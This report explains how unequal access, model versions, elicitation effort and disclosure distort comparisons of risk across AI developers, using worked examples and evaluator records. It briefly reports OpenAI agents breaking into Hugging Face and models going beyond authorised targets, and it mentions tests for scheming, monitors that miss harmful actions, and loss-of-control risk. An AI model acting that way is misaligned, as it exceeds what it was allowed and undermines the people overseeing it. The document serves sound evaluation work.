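# Comparing risk across AI developers when the evidence on each is unequal

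## Why the same evaluator can know different things about different developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of these models comes from the companies themselves, which have a stake in what is reported. Outside evaluators therefore test the models, read the companies' documents and publish their findings. Many readers want a comparative judgement from these findings: whether one developer or its model poses more risk than another, less, or about the same. This is difficult because an evaluator rarely has the same evidence about each developer.

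METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests frontier models, has very different access to different developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations. Twelve are of models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR marks them all as partnerships. The other three are of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Access also differs between the partners. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, called the scope of these assessors' access very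 narrow and said that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. METR therefore knows Anthropic largely from the inside, OpenAI less so, and DeepSeek about as well as any capable outsider could.

These differences arise because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that companies usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work. There is a good reason for some of the secrecy, since certain details would help attackers and others would help competitors.

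### Who evaluates, and what the work consists of

Besides METR, the nonprofits include Apollo Research, which investigates whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce, which studies how models behave. Governments also have institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, both institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Rating projects such as AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade whole companies, largely on what the companies have made public.

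These bodies do two different kinds of work, which Buck Shlegeris (2026) of Redwood Research calls fact generation and evidence analysis. An evaluator generates a fact by testing whether a model can break into a server, and analyses evidence by reading a developer's account of such tests and deciding whether it supports the claim that the model is safe. Shlegeris classes METR's and the UK institute's tests of dangerous abilities as fact generation and the rating projects as evidence analysis. He suspects that the two call for different skills, and that companies will report most of the relevant facts themselves, with outsiders generating only a small part.

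Evidence can become unequal at either point. A tester may get fewer days with one company's model than with another's, or may get an older model. An analyst may get less information about one company, and any inequalities in the testers' working conditions also affect the analyst's evidence.

### Terms

Risk here means the chance and severity of harm from a developer's models, given their capabilities and safeguards. A capability is something a model can do, such as writing code that attacks a hospital's network. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as a filter that blocks requests for that code. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which developers assess capabilities first and safeguards second. If a model crosses a capability threshold, they then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This order is useful because a very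 capable model with a strong filter may pose less risk than a weaker model with no filter.

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, and it may include outside findings. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for the model's system card. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

Access covers everything the evaluator may use: the model and its settings, information about it, internal documents and staff, and time. For the Mythos summary, METR could use the model through a programming interface and had some information from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access, including benchmark scores for internal models (those the company uses itself but has not released) and interviews with staff.

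Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. An evaluator who allows a model one attempt at a problem will see fewer solutions than one who allows ten.

The model version is the exact model under test, including its date, safeguards and reasoning setting. METR's Mythos summary, published on November 9, reports September 23 observations of one snapshot of the model. METR calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early" in its longer assessment.

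Redaction is the removal of information from a published report at the developer's request. In the longer assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Redaction is one part of disclosure, which also includes what a developer chooses to publish itself.

### One number, several unknowns

A reported result therefore has more in it than the developer's real risk. As a first approximation:

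reported result = real risk + access effect + version effect + elicitation effect + disclosure effect + chance

Each of these differences can raise or lower the reported risk. Weak elicitation usually lowers it, because the model seems less capable than it is. Testing an old model version also lowers it if the developer's newer models are more dangerous, but raises it if the developer has since improved its safeguards. Disclosure terms determine which findings reach the reader. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models.

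Subtracting one developer's equation from another's leaves one known number, the reported difference, and five unknowns: the difference in real risk and four differences in evidence. Chance adds further uncertainty. A reported gap of 20 points might reflect a real gap of 20 points and equal evidence. It could just as well reflect no real gap and 20 points' worth of harder testing, or a real gap of 10 points in the opposite direction, outweighed by 30 points of evidence effects. One report per developer is not enough to distinguish these cases. If the evaluator works under the same conditions at both companies, and those conditions affect both models equally, the four evidence terms cancel.

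The problem also arises outside frontier models. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that differences in access, reporting rules and data collection can produce apparent differences in performance. Its example is the self-driving car company Waymo. Public databases record incidents, but calculating an incident rate also requires the miles driven. The rate in a safety analysis of Waymo's cars could be calculated only with access to the system's mileage data.

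The effect of evidence is easier to see when the developer stays the same and only the evidence changes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 report by Anthropic on how far AI speeds up its own research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Both versions are of the same report by the same company, so the difference in impression comes from disclosure.

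A second case is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models to the data raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The increase reflects both access to internal models and the use of newer ones. Even for a single developer, the two figures alone do not show how much each contributed.

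### Two developers of equal risk

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have identical models and safeguards. Each model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task, such as breaking into a test server, on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each company runs a monitor that inspects the first success and misses it 5% of the time. A user who can try ten times gets at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance that this user succeeds and the monitor misses the first success is 0.65 × 0.05, or about 3.3%, at both companies.

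Alder gives the evaluator three weeks and access to its files, which include drills showing that its monitor misses 5% of successful attempts. Birch gives the evaluator eight days and no files. The evaluator can run ten attempts at each task in three weeks, but only one in eight days. Without Birch's files, it also has to assume a miss rate for Birch's monitor. These periods are realistic. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 and eight days for the nonprofit SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5.

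| | Alder | Birch, assuming a monitor as good as Alder's | Birch, assuming a weak monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model completes in testing | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Successes the monitor misses | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Reported risk | 3.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Real risk | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If the evaluator gives Birch's monitor the benefit of the doubt, Alder looks more than six times as risky as Birch. If it assumes the worst, Birch looks about one and a half times as risky as Alder. Neither difference is real. In the second case, the evaluator has in effect multiplied Birch's real risk by 0.15 because it made too few attempts, and then by 10 because it could not see the monitor. (When effects multiply, the equation above holds for their logarithms.) A reader who sees only "5%" cannot recover the two factors.

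More testing of the same kind would not help. With 100 tasks the standard error on Birch's 10% is 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 tasks it is 0.3, but the evaluator would only become surer of a figure 55 points below what ten attempts would have shown. The example exaggerates the elicitation effect, because some real tasks are beyond a model however often it tries, so repeated attempts usually gain less than independence implies. The effect would be smaller on real tasks, but it would not disappear.

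It is tempting to conclude that openness always counts against a developer, or always in its favour. METR's record supports neither view. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had supplied extra non-public material, and METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A developer that wrote no such report, or showed its material to nobody, would have escaped this criticism. (A weak argument for low risk is also not evidence of high risk, though a hurried reader may take it that way.)

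METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR could not get comparable answers about models it evaluated without the developer's involvement, so identical test scores for GPT-5 and one of those models would deserve different degrees of trust.

The same private evidence can support both a reassuring conclusion and a worrying one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026),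 written for METR two weeks earlier, relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Since reviews of two sections of one company's report can rest on such different evidence, comparing reports on two companies requires at least as much care.

### Who relies on the comparison

Governments use evaluations when they buy AI systems and enforce the law. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, models may become hard to vet for high-stakes government use, which could undermine the aims of the EU's AI Act and of state laws in California and New York. A government that trusts a wrong ranking may buy the riskier system, or send its few inspectors to the safer company.

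Outside assessment appeals to business customers partly because they need not do their own. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit, since firms with little safety expertise, as well as investors and insurers, can rely on a shared judgement. But a mistake in that judgement spreads to everyone who relies on it. For example, an insurer that took Birch's 0.5% at face value would charge far too little for cover.

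Staff at AI companies also read these comparisons, and they can often see where an evaluator has gone wrong. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some Google DeepMind employees then found the project less credible. An evaluator that makes such mistakes can lose the readers best placed to act on its criticism. The public, by contrast, can hardly correct a ranking that even specialists would struggle to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify.

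A wrong ranking also changes what developers do next. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. If Alder gets the worse verdict because it allowed three weeks of testing, its managers have a reason to offer eight days next time.

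## Deciding what is being compared, and at what date

The effects of access, version, elicitation and disclosure cancel out only when the evaluator measures the same thing at both companies. "Alder is riskier than Birch" could refer to one model or everything a company does, to a product on sale or a model that only staff can use, and to the danger this month or two years from now. The evaluator should make these choices and write them down before the evidence arrives, because otherwise it will tend to make them according to what each company happened to provide.

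### One model or the whole company

Models are easier to compare than developers, because an evaluator can run the same test on two models and compare the scores. A government that wants to buy a product also needs to know about that product. But some of the risk lies outside the model. In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, whereas the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Such tests cannot show whether anyone monitors the AI agents that a company runs on its own servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing a company's safety and security practices, which extend well beyond any one model.

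The usual sign of a mismatch is that the headline is about companies but the data is about models. Developers sell several models at once, and these can differ a good deal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the two about five points apart on that benchmarking firm's scale, about the same gap as between Astra and its predecessor. An evaluator who tested only Sol would get a different impression of OpenAI from one who tested only Astra.

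The ranking can also depend on which ability is measured. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on the software benchmarks, 164 to 167. Anyone making a claim about risk therefore has to specify the harm as well as the model.

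### Public or internal models

Public models are the ones that criminals and careless customers can use, and any capable outsider can test them. Internal models are often more capable, and they can do harm before any customer sees them, for instance by sabotaging research. An evaluator may be free to publish results on internal models at one company but not at another, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI illustrates. If it then compares the first company's internal model with the second's public one, the first company will usually look more dangerous because its model is newer. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the public models and reporting on the internal one separately.

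A comparison of public models also has to define "public". Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026 and to everyone on October 13, according to the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157. A comparison dated October 5 would therefore have placed Google nine points higher if it counted the release to partners as public.

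### With or without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do if someone stole it, got round its filters or used it inside the company with the filters off. Testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from it. The two tests can rank developers in opposite orders. Suppose that, without safeguards, developer Alder's model completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts and developer Birch's in 20%, making Alder twice as risky. If Alder's filter lets through 5% of harmful requests and Birch's lets through 20%, the rates with safeguards are 2% for Alder (0.40 × 0.05) and 4% for Birch (0.20 × 0.20), making Birch twice as risky. An evaluator who compared Alder's 40% without safeguards to Birch's 4% with them would report a tenfold difference that exists under neither condition.

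Published figures do not always make clear whether a model was tested with its safeguards on. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. It gives that condition only for the older model. If OpenAI tested both models without safeguards, the improvement is in the model itself, but if Astra had its safeguards on, they might account for some or all of it.

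Some systems also switch models partway. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work. Anthropic said the fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions on average. This hardly matters for ordinary work, but if dangerous requests trigger the fallback, an evaluator testing only such requests might mostly be measuring Opus 4.8 under Fable 5's name.

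### Present risk or readiness for later risk

An evaluator can test for present risk now. The drawback, as Buck Shlegeris points out, is that present risks are inconsequential and will probably stay so until shortly before they become severe, so a run of reassuring results would give little warning. Assessing readiness avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to assume which dangers are coming, and many readers will dispute the assumptions. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even months ahead. If that is right, a finding about present risk soon becomes outdated, and a finding about readiness depends on a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence.

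An evaluator can spot a mismatched comparison by checking what kind of evidence they have on each developer. Suppose one developer, Alder, has a dangerous model and a careful plan for the next one, while another, Birch, has a weak model and no plan. Birch does better on present risk and Alder on readiness. An evaluator who had seen only Alder's plans and Birch's test results would think well of both, because they would be judging Alder on readiness and Birch on present risk.

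### Making comparison easy or hard

An evaluator also has to decide how far its findings should lend themselves to comparison at all. Shlegeris sorts thirteen projects and types of third-party assessment by several features. Besides separating fact generation from evidence analysis, he notes whether the published conclusions rest on company secrets, whether the evaluator keeps secrets of its own, and whether it writes its own assessment or reviews someone else's. He also rates how easily readers can use the results to compare developers. Nine of his thirteen entries appear here:

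| Assessment | Conclusions rest on company secrets | Present risk or readiness | Comparison across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK institute | No | Present | Easy |
| US government evaluation of DeepSeek | No | Present | Easy |
| Apollo Research's tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own goals) | No | Present | Hard |
| Attempts to break into a company's systems, with its permission | Yes | Present | Hard |
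| METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Yes | Present | Hard |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Slightly | Present | Very hard, deliberately |
| AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index | No | Both | Easy |
| Ratings of risk management by the nonprofit SaferAI | No | Readiness | Easy |
| Audit scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Both | Easy |

Shlegeris thinks comparison makes more sense for evidence analysis than for fact generation, but his own classification offers little support for this. He rates three of the six fact-generating entries as easy to compare, and two of the five analytical ones. Ease of comparison is much more closely related to whether an entry uses company secrets. Five of the seven entries that use none are easy to compare, but only one of the six that use some is, and that one is still a proposal.

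He argues that comparability is good if the aim is to press companies to behave better, but probably bad if the aim is to tell people how much risk there is overall and the evaluator needs confidential material to do it, because developers have more to lose by sharing that material when they can be compared. An evaluator with the second aim might therefore make comparison hard, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* does by not attributing its confidential findings to particular companies.

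Suppose an evaluator asks four developers for their incident records, and one of them has a bad failure to hide. That company loses $8 million in sales if the report names it. If the report discloses the failure without naming the company, and customers suspect all four equally, it loses $2 million. A company that values the evaluator's advice at $5 million will share its records in the second case and refuse in the first, so an evaluator that insists on naming companies won't see the record it most needs. However, when the report leaves out the name, the other three companies also lose $2 million each for a failure that was not theirs, so a developer confident of its own record may prefer to be compared by name.

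The public record so far supports only a modest version of the claim. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months after METR had criticised its risk report, so public criticism does not always lead a company to refuse access. But METR was not ranking Anthropic against a rival, and Anthropic could redact what METR wrote. Low grades also put little pressure on people who do not believe them, such as the Google DeepMind employees who doubted AI Lab Watch.

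A developer can withhold incident records, but it cannot easily stop outsiders from testing a model on public sale. An evaluator can therefore publish a comparison based on tests of public models, and report confidential findings in a separate document that either covers one company or names none. However, the comparison then leaves out some of the most informative evidence.

### Risk in itself, or risk compared with rivals

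Absolute risk is the total risk from a model, and marginal risk is the difference between that risk and a baseline, such as what the model's user could do without any AI. The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes marginal risk as the easier of the two to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. It lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

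The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of model. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine, 15% with the best model already available and 20% with a new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points against the first baseline and 5 against the second. When the GovAI brief appeared, the baseline in Amazon's safety policy was existing tools "such as internet search", while Microsoft's also included available models with downloadable weights. Results reported under these two policies would not be comparable even if the tests were identical.

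Some companies let a rival's conduct affect their own safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred openly or by implication to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause had more conditions, requiring the company to rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

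Meta's threshold has an odd consequence. A model counted as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count, since the attack could go ahead without either one. (Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the rule in practice.)

One reasonable argument for these clauses is that a company's expensive filter may do little for anyone's safety if criminals can already use an equally capable model without one. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if the criminals know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second such model adds to the harm. The risk of losing control also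 adds up, since two models that each carry an independent 1% chance of it carry almost 2% between them. They also note that the practice is unusual. An aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The clauses also mean that an evaluator cannot judge one company against its own policy without first judging another. Suppose Alder and Birch each block 95% of harmful requests and each have a clause like OpenAI's. Birch publishes little, and Alder wrongly estimates that Birch blocks only 80%. Alder lowers its own rate to 85%, which is still above the estimate. Birch sees Alder's new figure and lowers its rate to 90%. Each still blocks more than it believes the other does, but because of Alder's wrong estimate, three times as many harmful requests now get through at Alder and twice as many at Birch. OpenAI's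 requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent such mistakes, but Williams and colleagues warn that companies may lack the information to verify a rival's safeguards.

The evaluator can keep its own findings out of this loop by using one fixed baseline for every developer, such as a novice with a search engine and no AI model. It can report separately whether a company's policy lets the company relax its precautions when rivals do. The evaluator should also state which version of the policy it read, because these policies can change within months. Google DeepMind, for example, introduced its clause in February 2025 and revised it that September.

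### What four months are worth

Dates matter for models even more than for policies. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The difference to expect from dates alone is therefore:

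expected difference = 14 × months apart ÷ 12

Over four months, this comes to 4.7 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November *Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. If two developers were exactly level, an evaluator who tested the newest model of one and a four-month-old model of the other could expect a gap almost as large as that between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

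Release dates probably do not explain all of Fable 5.2's lead. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gap corresponds to about 130 days of progress. GPT-6 Astra does not appear in the data that Epoch used on September 1, so the two releases were probably at most ten weeks apart, which would account for less than 3 points. But leads on the index change quickly. The table shows each company's best model on the index over one autumn.

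| When Epoch reported the scores | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after GPT-6 Astra's release | Fable 5.1, 164 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | OpenAI by 2 |
| October 23 | Opus 5.5, 169 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Level |
| November 11 | Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Anthropic by 5 |

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed both models at the top of the index. An undated statement that one company's models are more capable would have been true in only some of these weeks.

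The date of the score also matters, separately from the date of the model. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between the first two rows in the table, although Epoch was scoring the same model. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can shift a model's score. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's original 166 would give a lead of 8 points instead of 5. Epoch has since changed its statistical method too, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. The evaluator should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

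Five points is also not far outside the range of uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading model of April 2026, runs from about 159 to 165. With the new method, Epoch can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, although both had scored 169 in October.

Subtracting 4.7 points for every four months is appropriate only for some questions. If Birch has a newer model on sale than the one the evaluator tested, the version effect is an error, and the best remedy is to test the newer model. Subtraction is a poor substitute because the rate of 14 points a year describes the best models across the whole industry, while a single developer advances in jumps. If Birch has nothing newer, the public is exposed to the older model, and subtracting anything would hide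 a real difference.

The index measures capability, not risk. It doesn't account for safeguards, who can use a model, or what the model tends to do unprompted, and Epoch cautions that a specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, shows why a lower score need not mean lower risk. It scored 160 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, 11 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download the model and run it without a filter, so it may currently pose a greater risk of cyberattacks than a stronger model with good safeguards.

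### Stating the claim

Once the evaluator has made these choices, it can write down the claim that its evidence is to support or refute. For Alder and Birch, the claim might read:

> On December 1, 2026, Alder's most capable public model posed a greater risk than Birch's of helping a novice break into a hospital's network. The comparison uses the versions on general sale that day, each at its highest reasoning setting and with the safeguards ordinary customers meet. Risk means how much the model raises the novice's chance of success compared with having a search engine and no AI model. The claim does not cover internal models, later versions or either company's readiness for more capable models.

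## Giving every model the same test and the same effort

The claim about Alder and Birch specifies the date, the harm, the model versions, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. It leaves open how many times each model may try to break into the network, what tools it has, how long it may work and what counts as success. If the evaluator makes these choices differently for the two companies, the elicitation effect no longer cancels out and can be large enough to reverse the ranking.

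### What has to match

| What to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One model gets an older and easier set of problems |
| Prompts | The instructions happen to suit one model better |
| Tools | Only one model can run its code and correct the errors |
| Attempts | One model gets ten tries and the other gets one |
| Budget | One model has to stop halfway through the long tasks |
| Reasoning setting | One model runs at maximum effort and the other at its default |
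| Safeguards | A filter blocks some of one model's answers |
| Scoring | The grader accepts partial answers from one model only |

Official guidance is stricter about scoring than about prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which nine countries and the European Union developed for outside evaluators, recommends always using the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the question. An evaluator comparing how two models respond to the same prompt has to hold it constant, but finding out what each model can do at its best may require a different prompt for each.

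In automated evaluations, another AI model often grades the answers. The Network advises evaluators to check a sample of the grader's marks against human judgement, and when comparing developers it makes sense to do this separately for each one's model. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly, but the grader also passes 10% of Alder's wrong answers and 2% of Birch's. Alder then scores 46% and Birch 41%.

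The same model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, because hosts may set different limits on how much text it can process or compress its weights to save memory. The Network warns that this is a particular risk when evaluators run a model on their own servers, as they often do with models whose weights anyone can download. It recommends running a small trial first to check that the scores roughly match published ones. Without that check, a low score for a Chinese open-weight model might come from a badly configured server.

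### Counting attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose Model A succeeds on 20% of attempts and Model B on 40%, and the evaluator gives A ten tries and B one. A's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and B's is 40%, so the less capable model looks more than twice as dangerous. With ten tries each, the figures are 89% for A and 99% for B. Even three tries for A against one for B would put A ahead, at 49%.

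Giving both models the same number of attempts restores the right order, but the size of the gap still depends on that number. B leads by 20 percentage points after one attempt, 30 after three and only 10 after ten, because by then both models are close to 100%. Near that ceiling, failure rates show the difference more clearly than success rates. After ten attempts, A has an 11% chance of having failed every time, and B has a 0.6% chance.

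The evaluator also has to decide how to turn several attempts into one score. This table gives three ways of scoring the same three attempts.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three | 49% | 78% |
| Average success rate | 20% | 40% |
| At least two successes in three | 10% | 35% |

B leads under every rule, but A would lead if the evaluator scored A by the first rule and B by the second. The right rule depends on the harm. An attacker who breaks into a server knows at once which attempt worked, so one success in three is enough. A novice who gets three different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which is right, in which case the average is closer to the real danger.

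The more tasks a model can never solve, the more the formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts. A model that always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also succeeds on 20% of attempts, but after ten tries it has still solved only 20% of the tasks. The real figure for Model A after ten tries could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 89%. The overall average is the same across that range, so the evaluator needs the results of each attempt at each task to find the real figure.

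### How long each model may work

A model can also use extra computing power to work longer on a single attempt, trying different approaches and correcting its mistakes. Evaluators measure this work in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits on several benchmarks. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped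 improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, so unequal budgets should distort a comparison of hacking ability more than one of medical advice.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. In software engineering and cybersecurity, AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on one that would take a week. The limit therefore has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 80% probability. For the best current models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

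An evaluator that gave Birch the smaller budget and Alder the larger could therefore report a sevenfold difference between equally capable models. AISI had earlier estimated, using fixed budgets of 2.5 million tokens, that the best models' horizons on these tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

Equal token budgets would prevent this error, but a small budget can still hide a real difference, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in AISI's estimates was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If Alder's model is newer than Birch's, testing both with the same small budget will tend to make them look more similar than they are.

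*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, recommends comparing generations of models at matched compute budgets over a wide range. This gives the evaluator a curve of scores for each model instead of a single score. If one model's curve is higher throughout, that model ranks higher at every budget tested. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to say which budget the claim assumes. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget tested gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

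Few outside evaluators can afford to keep raising the token budget until every model's success rate levels off. In March 2026 AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget twentyfold adds about 13, and gaining another 3 requires doubling the budget again. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

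### Identical settings, equal budgets or best effort

An evaluator can run every model with identical settings, give every model the same budget but adapt the other settings to each model, or try to get each model's best performance. All three approaches are defensible, but each has its own bias.

Identical settings are the easiest to explain and check, but they favour whichever model they happen to suit, often the one on which the evaluator developed its prompts and tools. On a test of dangerous abilities, the favoured model looks more dangerous. Suppose Alder's model scores 30% with a standard prompt and 45% with one written for it, while Birch's scores 35% and 40%. Birch's model scores higher with the standard prompt, even though Alder's does when each has its own. The settings may also be identical in name only, since "high" reasoning may involve different amounts of work at different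 companies.

An equal budget avoids some of these problems, but the evaluator has to choose whether to set it in dollars or tokens. If Alder charges $2 for a million tokens and Birch charges $10, then $100 buys 50 million tokens from Alder and 10 million from Birch. Equal spending makes sense for a claim about criminals with limited money. However, it makes the cheaper model look more dangerous, and a price cut can change the result even if neither model has changed. Equal token budgets remove the effect of prices, but they favour models that use fewer tokens for the same work, and companies divide text into tokens differently.

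Best effort suits claims about what a skilled and determined attacker could do, because such an attacker would also adapt to the model. However, it favours the model that the evaluator knows best or has spent the most time on. If three engineers spend a month on Alder's model and one spends a week on Birch's, part of Alder's score will reflect the engineers' work rather than the model.

Some of that advantage may even be luck. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 40%. Chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If they vary independently, the best of the twenty scores will average about 53%. An evaluator that did this for Alder but tried only one prompt for Birch would, on average, find a difference of about 13 points between equally capable models.

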